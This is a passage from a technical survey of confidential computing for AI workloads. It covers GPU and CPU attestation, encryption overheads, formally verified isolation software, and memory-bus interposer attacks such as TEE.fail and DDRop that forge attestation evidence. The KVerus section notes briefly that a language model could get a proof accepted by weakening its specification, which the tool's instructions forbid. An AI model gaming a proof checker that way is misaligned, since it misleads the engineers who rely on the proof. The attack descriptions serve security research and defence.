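The GPU's report does not identify the VM that the GPU serves, so an operator could relay the nonce to a genuine H100 in another building and run the model on an unprotected GPU. Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a different server from the program that requests the token, so the two halves of a token may describe different machines.

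The software in the VM prevents this substitution. The driver sets up the session keys with one particular GPU, and unmodified software requests the report from that same GPU. The hospital uses the CPU's report to check that the software is unmodified. The link therefore depends on a CPU measurement that covers the driver and the program collecting the evidence, and on a CPU signing key that nobody has stolen. In 2025, researchers with stolen CPU keys passed GPU attestation without a protected VM.

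CENSUS tried to build the whole chain in April 2025, on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100s. Intel's composite attestation did not work there because of compatibility problems. CENSUS joined the two reports by hand instead:

1. The client sent a nonce. A server inside the VM created a key pair and a certificate, and put the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the TDX quote.
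2. The client checked Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
3. The client opened an encrypted connection and checked that the server presented the same certificate.
4. Over this connection, the server attested the GPU with NVIDIA's service and returned the result, which the client checked.

The certificate shows that the GPU result came from the attested VM. But the server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to rely on the server's software to ensure that the GPU report was recent, as well as that it came from the right GPU.

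The separate CPU and GPU checks generally worked, but the VM crashed with an NVIDIA driver newer than the one the deployment guide specified, and CENSUS could not split the H100 among several customers. Google provided a tool for checking the measurement of its virtual firmware but did not publish the firmware's source code. CENSUS also reported a bug in Intel's verification service, and advises clients to compare the token with the original quote rather than rely on the verdict alone.

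By June 2026, Intel had documented composite attestation for the H100 and B200 on customers' own hardware and at some unnamed cloud providers.

### Hopper and Blackwell

Large models often run on several GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The intermediate results sent over these links depend on the prompt, so someone who could record them might learn about the prompt.

| | Hopper H100 and H200 | Blackwell B200 and B300 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
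|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext, inside the chip package | Inside the package; no encryption listed | Separate chips, with encrypted traffic |
| Route from CPU to GPU | Encrypted staging buffer | Encrypted staging buffer | Encrypted staging buffer |
| GPUs per confidential VM | One, or exactly eight | Up to eight | One, as of August 2025 |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Not applicable with one GPU |

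Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and their four switches to one VM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic in plaintext to improve performance. The mode keeps other customers out, but someone with physical access to the links could read or alter the data crossing them.

NVIDIA's white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, updated in August 2025, says that a VM can have up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but the release notes from the same month allow only one GPU per VM and call the limit temporary. The white paper described what the hardware could do, and the software supported it several months later. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one reply says that the feature would come in a later driver, and a user then confirms that eight B200s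 work with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. Asad and Grunseid measured the same configuration in 2026 on driver 595.

The staging buffer is also meant to be temporary. Blackwell's hardware can encrypt the PCIe link, which would let an approved GPU read the VM's private memory directly. This needs support in the CPU, GPU, firmware and operating system. Gu and colleagues cite release notes for driver 590 in which both generations still use staging buffers, and they date the first Linux support to February 2026. The B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested still used the buffers.

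Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works on them, and NVIDIA's release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package. This evidence conflicts with Asad and Grunseid's statement that weights and prompts remain encrypted in GPU memory. The H100's memory is protected by being inside the package, where probing it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA counts such attacks as out of scope.

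### The cost in speed

| Hardware and workload | Measured by | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| H100, language models | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% |
| One B200, standard serving software | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% |
| One B200, serving software patched for CC mode | Asad and Grunseid | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, long replies | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5% |
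| Eight B200s, same model and replies | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |
| B300, 397-billion-parameter model | NVIDIA | 1.0–7.5% |

The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which advertises 98% of normal performance, although its 14 measurements average about 96%.

The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed in CC mode. Most of the cost on a single GPU comes from starting work on it. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds for each piece of work that the CPU submits with CC mode off and 15.7 with it on, so

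added time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds.

In one test, a server answered eight requests at a time, producing one token for each request per step. A step took 4.51 milliseconds with CC mode off and 6.79 milliseconds with it on. The 2.28-millisecond difference corresponds to about 185 submissions, which is how many the server was making. Programmers can record a sequence of submissions in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph and replay it as a single submission. In a synthetic test, CC mode made a step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with everything in one graph.

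The 34–39% loss has another cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In CC mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch that moved the copying to a separate worker removed almost all of the loss.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs reduces its bandwidth by about 10% to 18%, and no patch removes that loss. The effect is largest while the model processes the prompt, when the GPUs exchange the most data. On eight B200s with prompts of 1,024 tokens, performance fell by about 14% for replies of 256 tokens and by only a few percent for replies of 2,048. Workloads with long prompts and short replies, such as summarizing patient notes at a hospital, are closer to the 14% case.

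How the model is divided among the GPUs also affects the loss. On four B200s that shared the work of the model's attention layers, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. On eight that did not share this work, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to the division of work, but the two tests also used different models. All their results come from one machine, and most of the eight-GPU figures come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

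### What the host can still see

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that every request and response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. Gu and colleagues tested this for six kinds of traffic on an H100, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and found exceptions:

| Traffic | What the host can observe or change |
|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Can read message headers and can read and change queue positions |
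| Memory copies through the GSP | Can tell large copies from small ones by their timing |
| Reports of memory errors | Can see when a new error occurs |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Can read and change SEC2's queue positions and completion signals |
| Wiping of freed memory | Can read the commands and change the completion signals |
| CUDA traffic, including prompts, weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

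The first row describes the most serious confirmed finding. The driver encrypts the content of its commands, but the queue that holds them is in ordinary memory with its bookkeeping in plaintext. A table of the queue's addresses begins with the table's own address, so the host can easily find the queue by searching memory for a page whose first entry points to itself. The host might then be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue positions, although it cannot forge one without the key. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the bookkeeping too.

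The completion signals are unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. SEC2 checks the signature on each command to wipe memory, so the host cannot alter the command. However, the host can tamper with the signal that notifies the driver that the wiping is finished.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They describe the manipulations as possible and do not report an attack that recovered a prompt or changed a reply. The last row of the table matters most to the hospital because it contains the patient notes, but they could not check it. They saw NVIDIA's software fetch the right kinds of keys but could not tell whether it encrypted everything it should have.

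### Closed firmware and formal verification

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but the GPU firmware, the CUDA driver and the CUDA runtime library are closed. As a result, even basic facts about the design are uncertain. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, but in its patents it assigns attestation to SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not determine which one the H100 uses. Both are inside the trusted boundary, so the answer does not directly affect security, but an outside reviewer would need it to know which code to examine.

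When a measurement matches the reference values, it shows that the GPU is running the firmware that NVIDIA released. Outsiders cannot rebuild that firmware from source or read it for mistakes, as they can with Arm's open-source RMM.

NVIDIA uses formal methods on some of its firmware. Its SPDM project with AdaCore used SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove, for instance, that code never writes past the end of a buffer. With more effort, the tools can also prove that code meets a detailed specification. A proof about SPDM message handling would remove a common source of security bugs, but it would not show that the firewall blocks access to every dangerous register or that the copy engines never release plaintext.

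The white paper says that immutability and formal verification provide the foundation for a root of trust, but it names no theorem, no verified component and no proof that an outsider could rerun. Cremers and colleagues' proofs cover the SPDM standard but not NVIDIA's implementation of it. Proving isolation, as was done for Arm's firmware, would require the source code of the GPU's firmware and a precise model of the GPU's engines. Gu and colleagues found that both were proprietary.

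## Verified isolation software for cloud servers, 2024 to 2026

Cloud companies write much of the isolation software on the CPU side of their servers, so they can verify it without waiting for a chip maker to open its firmware. Microsoft Research verified a security module that runs inside AMD confidential VMs. Customers can identify the module in an attestation report, but it is a research prototype. Amazon Web Services (AWS) verified the core of a new isolation component in its hypervisor and put the component into commercial service, but it has not described a way for customers to check remotely that the component is running.

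### A security module inside the confidential VM

Ordinary VMs rely on the hypervisor for some security services. A confidential VM cannot, because its security model assumes the hypervisor is an attacker. AMD's solution is to run these services in a small module inside the VM. SEV-SNP has four VM privilege levels (VMPLs), and software at the highest, VMPL0, controls which memory the other levels may read, write or execute. AMD started its own module for VMPL0, the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM).

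*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) describes the first verified module of this kind. The module starts before anything else in the VM, sets aside private memory for itself, launches the guest operating system at VMPL3, then waits for requests. The guest can request that it lock the kernel's code against changes, extend a hash chain that records what the guest loads, or encrypt data with a key that the guest cannot access. For attestation, AMD's hardware signs a report of VeriSMo's identity, and VeriSMo signs the hash chain. A relying party can therefore check that the module keeping the record is the verified one.

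VeriSMo treats both the hypervisor and the guest operating system as hostile. The main theorems concern memory that belongs to VMPL0 alone:

- **Confidentiality.** If VeriSMo has a secret at some physical location, anyone else who succeeds in reading that location gets only ciphertext. The guest operating system shares the VM's encryption key, so the hardware must refuse its reads altogether.
- **Integrity.** Let s be a state of the machine and s′ any state that the attackers can reach from it. If VeriSMo can read address a in both states, then read(s, a) = read(s′, a).

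An attacker can still make a read fail, as in the Arm CCA theorem.

#### A hypervisor that can act between any two instructions

Ordinary program proofs go line by line, and a fact established on one line holds on the next unless the program changes it. In a confidential VM, the hypervisor can interrupt at any moment and reassign a page, so a fact can stop holding even if the program didn't change it. VeriSMo also runs on several cores at once. Zhou and colleagues split the proof in two to handle the hypervisor and the other cores separately.

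The upper layer is a model of the machine, based on AMD's manual. It includes SEV-SNP's table of page owners, in which each entry records the guest address of a physical page and whether the VM has accepted, or "validated", the page. If the hypervisor changes an entry, the hardware cancels the validation. A validated guest address therefore maps either to the same physical page as before or to nothing, provided that VeriSMo never validates an address twice. The proof states such requirements as preconditions on individual instructions. Under other preconditions, VeriSMo must not give the guest access to VMPL0's private pages or map two of its own addresses to the same physical page.

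The lower layer of the proof shows that VeriSMo's Rust code meets every precondition. This layer can leave out the hypervisor because the upper layer guarantees that private memory behaves like ordinary memory or fails. The code is annotated for Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and each piece of memory has a permission that no code can copy. A function can use the memory only if it has the permission. When several cores share data, a lock holds the permission and passes it to one core at a time. Permissions are used only in the proof, and the compiler removes them from the finished program.

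Verus also tracks secrets by attaching to each sensitive variable the set of values that an observer would consider possible. The set for a fresh key contains every possible value, while the set for a public value contains only one. VeriSMo is not allowed to compare secret values or use them as memory addresses, since the resulting branch or memory access could reveal them.

#### The page that nobody cleared

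While proving the confidentiality theorem, the team found a flaw in VeriSMo that was also in AMD's module. Suppose physical page K contains VeriSMo's secret key and guest address g belongs to the guest operating system.

1. The guest asks VeriSMo to share the page at g with the hypervisor. VeriSMo cancels its validation and records g as shared.
2. The hypervisor changes its tables so that g leads to K.
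3. The guest asks VeriSMo to make g private again. VeriSMo validates the page now at g and gives the guest permission to use it.
4. The guest reads the key.

VeriSMo had correctly verified that g belonged to the guest and had taken a lock to keep other cores away, but neither step protects against a hypervisor that swaps the physical page. The hardware would detect the swap only when VeriSMo next tried to use K at its old address, after the guest had read the key.

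The fix is to clear a page after validating it and before giving it to the guest. In the proof, the permission for a newly validated page can't be used until the code clears the page. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in early May 2023, and AMD fixed it. COCONUT SVSM, which replaced AMD's module, reused much of AMD's code and still contained the flaw at an early stage.

#### Cost and remaining trust

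The proof did not make VeriSMo slow. In a general Unix benchmark, a guest ran almost as fast with VeriSMo as without it, and about as fast as with a simpler module written in C. A round trip between the guest and VeriSMo takes about 12 microseconds, and making a page private takes 29. Locking the kernel takes 1.5 seconds with 8 GiB of memory, but happens only once per session.

Specifications and proofs for the implementation layer are about twice as long as the code, a much lower ratio than Komodo's. Verus checks everything in about six minutes on a 32-core machine. Rust requires programmers to mark blocks of code as "unsafe" if the compiler cannot check their memory safety. VeriSMo has 32 such blocks, while AMD's module had 150 and COCONUT had 235.

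VeriSMo's users must still trust the Rust compiler, Verus, a separately verified cryptographic library, the initial page table and the model of AMD's instructions. Its threat model excludes physical attacks. VeriSMo needs a protected interrupt mode that mainstream Linux did not support at the time, so the team tested it on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor with a modified Linux guest.

### Splitting Amazon's hypervisor

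Verified hypervisors existed before Amazon's. Columbia Engineering presented SeKVM, a research system, in 2021 as the first formally verified system for cloud computing. AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

The Nitro Hypervisor, which has run Amazon's virtual machines since 2017, also contains device drivers and business logic and was not designed for verification. AWS therefore moved the isolation code into a new component and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customers' memory. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the design to the separation kernel, which John Rushby described in 1981. A separation kernel is a minimal program that enforces boundaries and leaves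 all other decisions to other software.

The old hypervisor still decides which VMs to create, where to put them and when to run them. To do anything that touches a VM's state, it must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting. The engine controls the page tables that assign physical memory to each VM. Arm's RMM divides the work similarly. AWS supplies the processor, the engine and the hypervisor, and also runs the data centre, whereas with TDX or SEV-SNP the chip maker and the cloud operator are different companies.

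#### From restricted Rust to a specification

AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out features that complicate proofs, such as traits and dynamic dispatch (choosing which function to call while the program runs). The team defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Coq, and released its tools for reasoning about μRust programs as an open-source library, AutoCorrode.

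Each function has a contract with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The proof establishes total correctness:

from every state that satisfies P, the function finishes, and the resulting state satisfies Q.

This rules out endless loops, crashes and memory errors as well as wrong results. In one of Amazon Science's examples, a virtual CPU sends the engine a request to switch that same CPU on. The CPU must already be on to send the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. The formal version is long because it has to describe the rest of the system's state and every earlier check the request has passed.

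The prover works backwards from Q to find the weakest condition that guarantees the code will achieve Q, then shows that P implies this condition. For the expression x + y, the weakest condition is that the sum fits in the available bits.

A refinement proof connects these detailed contracts to a shorter specification, in which each hypercall is a single indivisible step. The security theorems are about this shorter specification.

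#### Confidentiality, integrity and permitted leaks

Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe the confidentiality theorem in a 2026 conference abstract as noninterference "up to permitted declassification flows". Declassification is the deliberate release of information that would otherwise be secret. A VM has to release some, for instance when it passes a value to the hypervisor in a request. The usual way to allow for this is to define D(s, x) as the information that step x may release from state s, and to prove that

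if s ≈ t and D(s, x) = D(t, x), then step(s, x) ≈ step(t, x),

where s ≈ t means, as before, that the observer sees no difference between the two states.

Two machines might differ only in a private register, which contains 0 on one and 1 on the other. If the engine copied that register into a public one without permission, the observer could then tell the machines apart, and the theorem would fail. If D permits the register's release, the theorem does not compare these two machines. Its strength therefore depends on how narrowly AWS has defined D and how much the observer can see. Chong and colleagues call their definition of the observer "expansive".

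The integrity theorem states that operations on one VM do not affect the private state of another. The contract for each request determines what the hypervisor may do to the VM that the request targets. According to Amazon Science, one rule the proofs enforce is that the engine always clears a VM's memory before reuse. VeriSMo and AMD's module had broken a similar rule.

### What the Amazon proof covers

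The Isabelle development includes models and specifications as well as proofs. It had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced it to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and 330,000 by June 2026. An off-the-shelf laptop could check the earlier version in half an hour, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL*, a reprint of an Amazon article.

Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". The 2026 abstract by Chong and colleagues gives a narrower list and is the better guide:

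| Part of the engine | Proof in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core requests for managing VMs | Covered |
| Power management for guests, and various utility requests | Covered |
| Handling of failed memory accesses and other aborts | Partly covered |
| Management of PCI devices | Not yet covered |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet covered |
| Locks and barriers between cores | Separate proofs in Verus and another framework, Iris |

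AWS and the trade press often describe the result more broadly. InfoQ (2026), for example, reported "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines". The theorems support that description for sequences of covered operations, and AWS relies on testing and review for the rest of the engine.

The published descriptions point to several assumptions:

- The processor works as the formal model of Graviton5 describes. AWS generates executable code from its specifications and uses it to test conformance.
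- The Rust compiler is correct, and the Isabelle definition of μRust gives programs the same meaning as the compiler does.
- The locks make it safe to treat a hypercall as one step, even though a Graviton5 has 192 cores. Li and colleagues spent much of their Arm proof on this point. AWS verified the locks, but Amazon Science leaves its explanation of concurrent code to a later article.
- The observer in the confidentiality theorem sees everything that a real attacker can see, including timing.

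#### What customers can check

InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would give customers access to the engine's code and proofs. This was still a plan when the engine became generally available in June, and Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS intends to let third parties inspect both. Outsiders can already use AutoCorrode, and a 2026 tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI included exercises from the project. Neither lets an outsider rerun the whole proof or compare it with the program on Amazon's servers.

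The public descriptions also do not show that a customer can attest the isolation engine. AWS offers attestation for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated machines split off from a customer's VM, and for whole instances through a virtual security chip called NitroTPM. AWS describes NitroTPM attestation as a way for customers to prove the integrity of their own instances. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists attestation and the isolation engine as separate features and mentions no measurement of the engine in a customer's attestation report.

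A hospital that rents a Graviton5 instance therefore relies on AWS to have installed the verified version. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) notes that enclave users must assume the hypervisor behaves correctly and without malice. The proof gives them a better reason to expect correct behaviour if AWS runs the program it verified, but doesn't protect them if AWS runs a different one.

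The evidence does not cover GPUs either. The first instance types with the engine, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose CPU machines. The code that manages PCI devices, which is how GPUs are usually attached, is among the parts not yet verified. AWS promises that its staff cannot access data on GPU instances, but this promise is based on the design of the older Nitro System, and AWSInsider (2024) reported it before the engine existed.

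### Checking AMD's and Intel's designs

VeriSMo's proof assumes that SEV-SNP works as AMD's manual describes. Researchers at the University of Florida and AMD examined the design itself in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*. They wrote a model of about 1,100 lines covering AMD's commands for launching, running, migrating and deleting a confidential VM, and used a solver to look for violations of 23 properties.

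All 14 confidentiality properties and all seven integrity properties held, including the rules that no VM may use another's encryption key or return to an earlier stage of its lifecycle. One of the two availability properties failed, as expected, because a hostile hypervisor can keep a VM from running by never scheduling it.

This is much weaker evidence than a proof about firmware. The model leaves out the Secure Processor's code, and some of the checks are simple. In the published example for page ownership, the program assigns a page to guest 42 and confirms that the table lists no other guest as its owner, but it does not search for a sequence of commands that could corrupt the table. None of the 21 security properties involves the privilege levels inside a VM, so checking them would not have exposed the leak in AMD's module.

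The same paper cites a study of Intel TDX by Witharana and colleagues that checked properties of a confidential VM's life cycle. It also describes Google's security review of the TDX Module, its loaders and part of the boot firmware. The review listed 81 possible avenues of attack and confirmed ten flaws. It improved the code but could not rule out other flaws.

### Whole platforms and their manuals

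A platform can be badly protected even if its processor is correct. Fiedler and colleagues found such a flaw in the ThunderX-1 by describing the hardware in their language, Sockeye, and using a solver to search for two steps that would change protected memory.

Sockeye uses induction to cover runs of any length, not just two steps. A developer proposes an invariant, for example that every open region lies outside the protected memory. The solver checks that the invariant holds after start-up, that no single step can break it, and that the protected memory cannot change while it holds. On the ThunderX-1, a single write by ordinary software breaks the invariant.

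Some of the other platforms are also relevant to servers. On AMD's Ryzen processors, Sockeye rediscovered Sinkclose, a flaw that let an operating system's kernel run code in a more privileged management mode. The ASPEED AST 2600, a chip widely used to manage servers remotely, always treats its network adaptor as trusted. Untrusted software able to program the adaptor could use it to read protected memory, so the adaptor's driver has to run on the protected side.

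The platform models range from about 1,500 to 9,700 lines. The longest is for NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, a small computer with a GPU, which was also the hardest to model because its manual is ambiguous about how its many components interact. For example, the manual does not specify the access rights where protected memory regions overlap. The eight platforms do not include a Graviton5, an AMD EPYC server processor or a data-centre GPU, so this method has not tested the hardware assumptions behind VeriSMo and Amazon's engine. It also would not reveal attacks on the memory bus, which these proofs do not cover.

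### AI-written proofs and the cost of change

A proof about firmware loses much of its value when the firmware changes and nobody updates the proof, as happened with Arm's RMM. Proofs may also need updating when the verification tools change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVERUS*, worked on the memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust. The module's developers had to adapt its proofs to new versions of the verification tool Verus eight times in six months.

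KVerus uses a language model to write Verus proofs. For a function without a proof, it collects the definitions the function depends on, up to three references away, and searches the project for theorems already proved. The model drafts a proof and Verus checks it. If Verus reports an error, KVerus adds the relevant part of the Verus documentation and prompts the model to repair the proof, up to ten times. Verus rejects mistaken or invented proofs, but the model could still get a proof accepted by weakening the specification or adding an assumption. The repair instructions forbid both, and engineers review the result.

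In Asterinas, KVerus proved 23 functions that nobody had proved before. The developers accepted its 1,387 lines, which make up 21% of the module's proof code. Liu and colleagues also removed existing proofs from three projects and asked KVerus to write new ones:

| Project | Proofs removed | KVerus | Repeated prompting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorems translated from Lean | 104 | 81 | 10 |
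| Memory allocator | 89 | 50 | 1 |
| Asterinas memory management | 166 | 52 | 5 |

Most of the gain on the kernel code came from giving the model the right context. Without its search for existing theorems, KVerus proved only seven of the 166 functions. These figures combine three attempts at each task and come from Claude Sonnet 4.0, a model far behind those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do with good tools.

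Liu and colleagues also ran into mistakes in the specification, an obstacle that better AI models may not remove. KVerus proved 10 of 15 steps in a model of how the kernel locks memory. Engineers found the mistakes when they examined the remaining five steps, and people then had to repair the specification.

AI and formal tools are also finding bugs in code that lacks full proofs. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS system that combines AI with automated reasoning to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software. Such a system could improve unverified firmware, but fixing the bugs it finds does not show that the firmware isolates its tenants.

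AI should reduce the work of updating proofs about isolation firmware after a change to the code or the verification tool. New features will still take more work. For example, the 2022 theorem about Arm's RMM has no rule for device assignment, so someone would have to write one before any program, with or without human guidance, could prove that the newer code obeys it.

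## Physical attacks on attestation, 2025 and 2026

The proofs about Komodo, Arm's RMM and VeriSMo cover a hostile operating system or hypervisor that can do almost anything in software, but they assume that nobody tampers with the connection between the processor and its memory chips. In their models, outsiders learn nothing from the traffic on that connection, and a successful read of protected memory returns what the protected program last wrote there. The analyses of attestation protocols also assume that the hardware keeps its signing keys secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke all of these assumptions on commercial servers with home-made circuit boards.

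Such a board, called an interposer, sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer records the traffic, and an active one changes it. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that someone watching the traffic could see which addresses an enclave used, because addresses travel unencrypted. But earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and projects that relied on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory.

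### What memory encryption leaves open

Server TEEs from Intel and AMD compute a ciphertext c from a secret key k, the physical address a and the data m:

c = E(k, a, m)

Because the address is an input, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But the formula doesn't change over time, so equal data at one address always gives equal ciphertext. Suppose the hospital's software writes the results of a yes-or-no test for four patients, one after another, to the same address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 7F, 2C, 7F and 7F. The observer cannot decrypt them but knows that the first, third and fourth patients had the same result. An observer who learns the first patient's result some other way can then work out the other three.

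Cryptographic programs can leak their keys this way. A program that makes signatures often uses a secret number to pick entries from a small table. Programmers write such code to take the same time whatever the secret is, but that does not protect against an observer who compares ciphertexts.

The formula also provides no freshness, meaning the processor cannot tell whether c is the latest value written to the address. If an attacker restores an old ciphertext or blocks a new one from arriving, the old one still decrypts to valid data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Under Li and colleagues' theorem about Arm's firmware, a realm's read either returns what the realm last stored or fails. On memory without freshness, a read can also return outdated data without failing.

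### Four attacks

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key and forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Stolen Intel attestation key and forged SGX and TDX quotes |
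| DDRop, September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the hypervisor | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory in plaintext and a false measurement in a valid report |

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, while Battering RAM and DDRop are active. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, and Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still exposed. Both 2025 attacks on DDR4 left open the possibility that newer servers were safe.

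Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe the TEE.fail attack in *Poster*. By watching memory traffic during a single signature, they recovered the private key of the Intel enclave that certifies the Quoting Enclave's key. They could then certify their own signing key and use it to sign quotes for confidential VMs that did not exist.

The machine had all of Intel's security updates. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, adds that a forged quote with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". Published estimates of the time needed for the attack range from three minutes, in a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to 15 minutes, in the Ritual employee's post.

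TEE.fail had a narrower result against AMD. AMD's newest server processors can hide a confidential VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it, and the team extracted an application's signing key from cryptographic software running inside a VM. They did not extract AMD's attestation key, which the Secure Processor handles, whereas Intel's enclaves keep their attestation keys in main memory.

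DDRop forges evidence without stealing any key. Its interposer makes selected writes disappear. By suppressing writes while the TDX Module was setting up a page table, De Meulemeester and colleagues gave a VM of their own access to any physical address. They used this access in two ways:

- They switched a victim's VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory, and then restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The victim's attestation status did not change.
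- They replaced the launch measurement of their own VM with that of a trusted program. The TDX Module then returned a valid report that contained the false value.

TDX freezes the launch measurement before a VM starts but stores it in memory that the attack can overwrite. Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks the switch to debug mode but not the false measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' statement that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier attacks had only read data from one.

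### NVIDIA evidence from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged programs in TDX. They chose two applications that rely on it, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, and ran the workloads without any TEE. They used their stolen Intel key to forge the CPU evidence. For the GPU, they presented NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own, and it passed verification.

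This attack works because only the VM's measured software ties the GPU's report to the VM, and an attacker with the CPU's key can forge a quote for any software. The attacker does not need to break the GPU's encryption or forge NVIDIA's signature. A hospital using such a service would have seen both checks succeed while the machine's owner could read its patient notes. TEE.fail therefore showed that composite attestation fails when the CPU's key is stolen, but not that anyone can read the memory of a GPU in CC mode.

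### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks are outside the protection they offer. Intel (2025) wrote that its server memory encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", cited a 2021 paper that stated this limit, and declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on DDR5 memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no plans for a mitigation.

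An update could not have fixed the hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption, and SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team had confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot stop their attack.

The reply is accurate, and Intel had published the limit years before. How much comfort it offers depends on who holds the machine.

#### A cloud with guarded buildings

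According to the Ritual employee's post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. These prevent a stranger from walking in with an interposer, and an insider would have to bring the equipment, install it on a live server and avoid leaving traces. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other routes, including tampering during delivery and governments that compel access. Most customers can still reasonably trust the data centre's physical security.

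The guards protect the hospital only if the hospital can tell that its attestation report came from a machine in the guarded building. An attacker can buy a server, extract its Intel key at home and try to pass the server off as the cloud company's. In the post's comparison of providers after TEE.fail, Google Cloud offered no signed statement that an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its buildings. Anyone could run Google's published virtual firmware on their own hardware and get a quote that looked the same. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestation did include a signature from the cloud company.

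#### An anonymous owner

Some blockchain networks used to admit any server that passed attestation, whoever owned it. The manufacturers' reply leaves these networks with no guarantee, because they relied on attestation instead of knowing and trusting the owner.

One dishonest owner can also expose everyone else's data. Secret Network runs programs on private data, and all its validators share one master key inside their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted one server's private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key, without attacking Intel's attestation enclaves. The WireTap team recommended that networks require further permission before they trust a new machine. According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or began to do so.

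#### An owner under inspection

If an auditor checks an AI model on servers that the AI company owns, or one state checks another's data centre, the suspected attacker is the owner, who has as much time with the hardware as it likes and employs the guards. The grant agency in Bicakci's example would also be a suspected attacker if it ran its scoring model on its own machines.

Intel advises relying parties to find out how well the owner protects the platform, but in this case the auditor would have to trust the party under inspection. A valid report is still some evidence that the owner has not altered the software, provided the owner would not open the server. If the owner is willing to open it, the auditor also needs physical safeguards, such as placing the server in a third party's building or inspecting it in person. A state may have a further advantage if the chip maker is within its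 jurisdiction. The Ritual employee thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they ship and that a government could demand them, but calls this argument speculative.

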